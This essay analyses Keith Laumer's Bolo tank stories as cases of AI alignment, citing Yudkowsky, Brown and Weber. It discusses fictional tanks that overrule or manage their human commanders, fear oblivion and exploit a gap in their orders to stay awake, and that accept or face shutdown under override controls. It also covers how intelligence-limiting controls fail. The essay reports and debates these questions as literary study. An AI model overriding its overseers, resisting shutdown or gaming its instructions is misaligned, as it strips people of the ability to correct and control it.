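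Nobody seems to have written about the Bolos and AI alignment in 2025 or 2026 either, although people were by then discussing whether fictional AIs could be models for real ones. LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, has a page called *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* that collects posts about stories developers could use to train language models to behave well. The posts run to January 2026, and the page doesn't mention the Bolos. Older fiction is welcome there if it needs only minor edits, but a series about tanks would probably need bigger ones.

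Brown comes closest to the idea when he compares the tanks with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require a robot, in order of priority, not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey humans, and to protect itself. Brown thinks such laws would be "wildly inappropriate" for a weapon. The laws restrict what a robot may do, whereas the Bolos' makers try to determine what a tank cares about by programming in military virtues. Brown admires the result but doubts that anyone will ever build a machine "as loyal and wise as a Bolo".

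Laumer's tanks often have loyalty without wisdom, or the reverse. A tank can obey its orders and harm the people it serves, or help them by disobeying. It can mean well and be badly wrong about the facts. It can also be loyal, helpful and well informed, and still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

### Whose orders?

Laumer's first Bolo story, "Combat Unit", opens with a tank mistakenly obeying one of the Enemy. The tank thinks an armored room looks like a trap but goes in because "the order has been given". Its captor had cut out its memory and most of its basic circuits and expected "a docile slave". With so much of its mind missing, the tank can't tell a stranger's voice from its commander's. Once it works out that the order was "not a legal command", it ignores the next one and heats the speaker cable until the creature at the microphone yells.

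The tank becomes harder for an enemy to use as it becomes more intelligent, which is also why the tanks direct themselves in Laumer's mock history. But the protection isn't very good. At the end of the story, a stranger calls and says he is the new commander. His proof is a recorded identification code, and the tank notes that it is "programmed to accept this". The tank has been out of touch for three hundred years and an enemy has just fooled it, yet it obeys the stranger at once. Anyone who had found the recording could presumably have taken command of the brigade.

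The same tank doesn't always wait for orders. In the battle it remembers proudly, it fires its main battery without permission, sure that the Commander will understand. After its escape, it takes charge of the brigade on the same reasoning. It acts on its own idea of what its commander wants, which is a valuable habit as long as that idea is right.

### "Field Test"

The humans in "Field Test" misjudge their tank's mind. When the People's Republic attacks and Cold City has to evacuate, the Concordiat's desperate commanders send out the first self-aware Bolo, a Mark XX called Denny, despite their mixed feelings about the new weapon. According to Thomas's summary in *Bolos*, the enemy bombards Denny with nuclear weapons, and the military observers are certain that it will retreat to save itself. Instead it advances, breaks the enemy line and drives the attackers back. The radiation is killing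 Denny by the time the project manager learns that it kept fighting "for the honor of the regiment".

Denny's makers put a new kind of mind in front of a threatened city without knowing what mattered to it most, and they got their explanation only after the battle. The tank happened to be braver than they thought, but this doesn't show that they had built it well, because they would have been just as unprepared for one that was worse than they thought.

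Denny's reason is also strange, because it leaves out the people of Cold City. Honor led the tank to protect them this time, but a regiment can also keep its honor by dying in a battle that does nobody any good. The new commander in "Combat Unit" asks for something like this when he orders the brigade to hold its position "to destruction if required", and the tank is simply glad to be on duty again.

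The enemy in "Field Test" is human, too. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "Friendly" AI as one whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. He allowed that an AI that kills someone might have extenuating circumstances, and defending a city could be one. Even so, the tank, Denny, shares the aims of the government that built it, and a soldier of the People's Republic would have had no reason to think it aligned with humanity.

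Yudkowsky also wanted a machine that would make the sensible decision rather than "blindly following a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers". The tank in "The Last Command" does the opposite when it nearly destroys a human city out of loyalty to orders from a war that ended seventy years earlier.

### Caesar

The title story of *Rogue Bolo* is about Caesar, an enormous Bolo tank named for its unit letters, CSR. Built under an Empire that rules a future Earth, Caesar knows more than anyone else and becomes humanity's only defense against an alien race. In Brown's account, it quickly realizes that it can't trust its human masters and soon starts managing them. Brown thinks the humans are lucky that the tank, though insubordinate, "remains unwaveringly loyal to the better interests of its human creators".

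In his *Introduction* to a 2010 Bolo anthology, Weber cites Caesar and Denny as an example of Laumer's carelessness about continuity. Each is supposed to be the first self-directed Bolo, but Denny is a Mark XX on a colony world and Caesar is a Mark XXX from our solar system. These differences also count against Thomas's belief that Laumer expanded one story into the other.

Brown's praise depends on the phrase "better interests", but Caesar itself decides what those interests are. Baen's blurb for the omnibus describes the same conduct as it might look to the humans, as "a war plan all its own, one that doesn't take humanity into account". The blurb is marketing, but people living under Caesar would have had trouble refuting it, because until the aliens were beaten they could not easily have told whether the tank had taken over for their good. Laumer was probably aware of this ambiguity,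 since he named the tank after a general who marched on Rome against the Senate's orders and became dictator.

The loyal tank doesn't just report the threat and wait for instructions, apparently because the humans are too foolish to act on a report. That works well in a farce about imperial officials, but it is weak support for trusting such a mind, because Laumer made the humans so stupid and the tank so able that obedience could only have led to disaster. The story offers little help to a reader wondering about a clever tank with moderately competent commanders.

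### Letting humans switch it off

Bobby, the tank in "A Relic of War", behaves very differently. Bobby is a Mark XXV with only a feeble remnant of its old intelligence, and it sits on a town green on a faraway planet and chats with the townspeople. When a Concordiat agent named Crewe arrives to destroy it, the townspeople see no danger in it and claim it as their salvage. Then, as Thomas tells it, Crewe's presence activates an ancient enemy buried in the battlefield where Bobby once fought, and Bobby saves the town. Crewe comes afterward to destroy the tank, and it accepts death as a soldier should.

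Weber is especially fond of this story. He points out that the humans who have to destroy old Bolos see this as murder, while the Bolos, who never forget that they are machines, take a different view. He also mentions a revelation about who finally decides Bobby's fate and calls the decision a betrayal, but doesn't say who makes it. Crewe never pretended to be Bobby's friend, so the betrayers are probably the townspeople, who defended their mascot when they thought it was harmless and have now watched it fight.

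Bobby is the best evidence for reading the Bolos as aligned. It fights when people need it and lets them destroy it when they don't. Crewe's caution is easier to defend after the battle, since people have just seen what a weapon buried and forgotten for years can do. But Laumer makes it fairly easy for Bobby to accept being destroyed, because the fight is over and no one will suffer if Bobby goes. The test would be harder if Bobby were certain that a second enemy lay under the town and Crewe refused to believe it. In that position, Caesar would presumably have ignored Crewe.

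It is difficult to admire both tanks consistently, because Caesar is good for overruling foolish humans while Bobby is good for submitting to a decision that may be foolish. A designer who wanted one machine to do both would have to give it an extremely reliable sense of when the humans are wrong, and trust that sense without being able to check it.

The tank in "Combat Unit" is less resigned than Bobby. Its most basic data include the statement "I fear oblivion", followed by a wish to continue performing its function. Anything with a job to do has some reason to stay in working order, but this tank is also rather crafty. It expects to wait 47 years for relief, and when it notices that the new commander hasn't told the brigade to drop to minimum awareness, it sees "no need to rectify the omission". It has plenty of power, so it gives itself and its comrades those years as free time.

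The passage is charming, but it shows a very powerful machine finding a gap in its instructions and using it to stay awake. Nobody is worse off, and the tank means to report its conclusions about time and death to its human superiors.

### Where the loyalty comes from

Laumer's stories never investigated why artificial minds submit to human command and sacrifice themselves for human interests, according to a 2015 review on the fan news site File 770. The reviewer, apparently the site's editor, Mike Glyer, is a big fan of the Bolos. He credits Tom Kratman with asking that question in "Big Boys Don't Cry", a novella about Maggie, a sentient war machine called a Ratha. Her owners consign her to salvage after her last mission, and the story goes back through earlier and earlier memories. The reviewer says that Elizabeth Bear's "Tideline", a Hugo-winning story about a crippled war machine, didn't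 investigate the question either.

Kratman's answer is in how humans train the Rathas. The reviewer calls the training horrifying, and convincing while you're reading. Afterward, the reviewer wondered whether any culture would deliberately choose such a crude process, and suspected satire. Kratman described the story as an attack on a "liberal meme" about the "easy, certain, and reliable programming of altruism".

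The complaint is almost entirely fair to Laumer, though he does show where a Bolo keeps its loyalty. In "Combat Unit" it is part of the personality center, a cell "without which I could not exist as an integrated entity". An enemy therefore can't remove the loyalty and keep the tank's mind, which explains why the captured tanks were useful only as wrecking machines. But Laumer doesn't explain how the engineers put the loyalty there or how they could know it would last for centuries. The reviewer thinks Iain Banks, whose novels about a society called the Culture have intelligent ships, did only a little better, since his answer seemed to be that you just program them that way.

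Laumer may have felt no need to explain the Bolos' loyalty because he was really describing soldiers. The tank in "Combat Unit" wears its battle honors on its turret, is shocked by the state of its hull and mourns a comrade who doesn't answer. Brown writes that the Bolos become "more allegory than a plausible extrapolation of technological trends". Weber thinks the humans' repeated betrayals of the tanks were at least partly a comment on how society treated members of the armed forces in the 1960s and 1970s. If the Bolos stand for veterans, readers already know that soldiers learn this loyalty from training and from one another.

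A mind that engineers have built from nothing needn't have any of this. Yudkowsky begins his argument by tracing stories about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades to human social instincts. The Bolos are plainly comrades. Laumer seems to have noticed the problem in "Field Test", where the observers assume that a machine under fire will want what a frightened man would want. But he corrects them by giving the machine another human motive, regimental pride.

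If the tanks are so much like people, their devotion may amount to servitude. The best support for this objection comes from Laumer's own *A Plague of Demons*, in which aliens turn a man, John Bravais, into a tank and he leads a revolt. Thomas says that Laumer describes a working tank's mind there just as he does in the Bolo stories. The uprising strongly reminds Weber of "Combat Unit".

The two plots are very close. In each, a captive tank recovers its mind, breaks its captors' hold on it and rouses the others. Bravais then prepares to carry what the SF Encyclopedia calls a "message of freedom to the stars", while the Bolo sends a distress call and waits for a commander.

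The Bolo knows what slavery is. It uses the word for the years when the Enemy ran the tanks as "mindless automatons", but not for its service to humans, because it wants to serve them. A defender of the stories could say that this is the difference between an aligned mind and a captive one. Bravais had a life and purposes of his own before the aliens took him, but the Bolo had no earlier self for its makers to suppress.

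The defense implies that a Bolo's makers can treat it as badly as they like without giving it a grievance, because they decide what it will mind as well as what it will want. Weber praises the tanks for knowing that humans have betrayed them and defending those humans anyway. Someone who thought the Bolos were people could argue that building them to behave this way was the worst thing their makers did to them.

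### Weber's override

In Laumer's stories, loyalty, identification codes and officials like Crewe keep the Bolos under control. The elaborate controls on a Bolo's mind came later, in Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995). In a chapter that Baen Books has put online, Weber explains that the early self-aware Bolos had fairly "bloodthirsty" personalities, and that their creators had a fear of machines that an ancient writer had called "the Frankenstein Complex" (the phrase is Asimov's). The creators therefore surrounded the tanks' minds with layers of override programming and gave a Bolo full use of its intelligence only in battle, leaving it with "the initiative of a rock" the rest of the time.

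In Weber's story the precaution backfires. Fighting was the only thing these tanks could do on their own, so an aging one whose circuits failed was more likely to go rogue. The job one agent is sent to do in "A Relic of War" became a policy. The Dinochrome Brigade spent decades hunting down abandoned Bolos and burning out their command centers, and the soldiers who did it hated the work.

Six years later Yudkowsky argued that designers mustn't rely on an AI having limited intelligence, because this method might work very well for a while and would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an advanced AI by force. Weber's half-awake tanks illustrate the first danger well, although their trouble comes from decay rather than growing too clever.

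Weber's heroine, the experimental Bolo Nike, is largely free of these limits. She speaks in a pleasant soprano, has opinions about her new commander's service record, and keeps a power rifle aimed between his eyes until she has checked his data. She dies for refusing an order from an officer who has turned traitor. The override enforces obedience to rank, so it destroys her for disobeying him, even though she was serving human interests better than he was.
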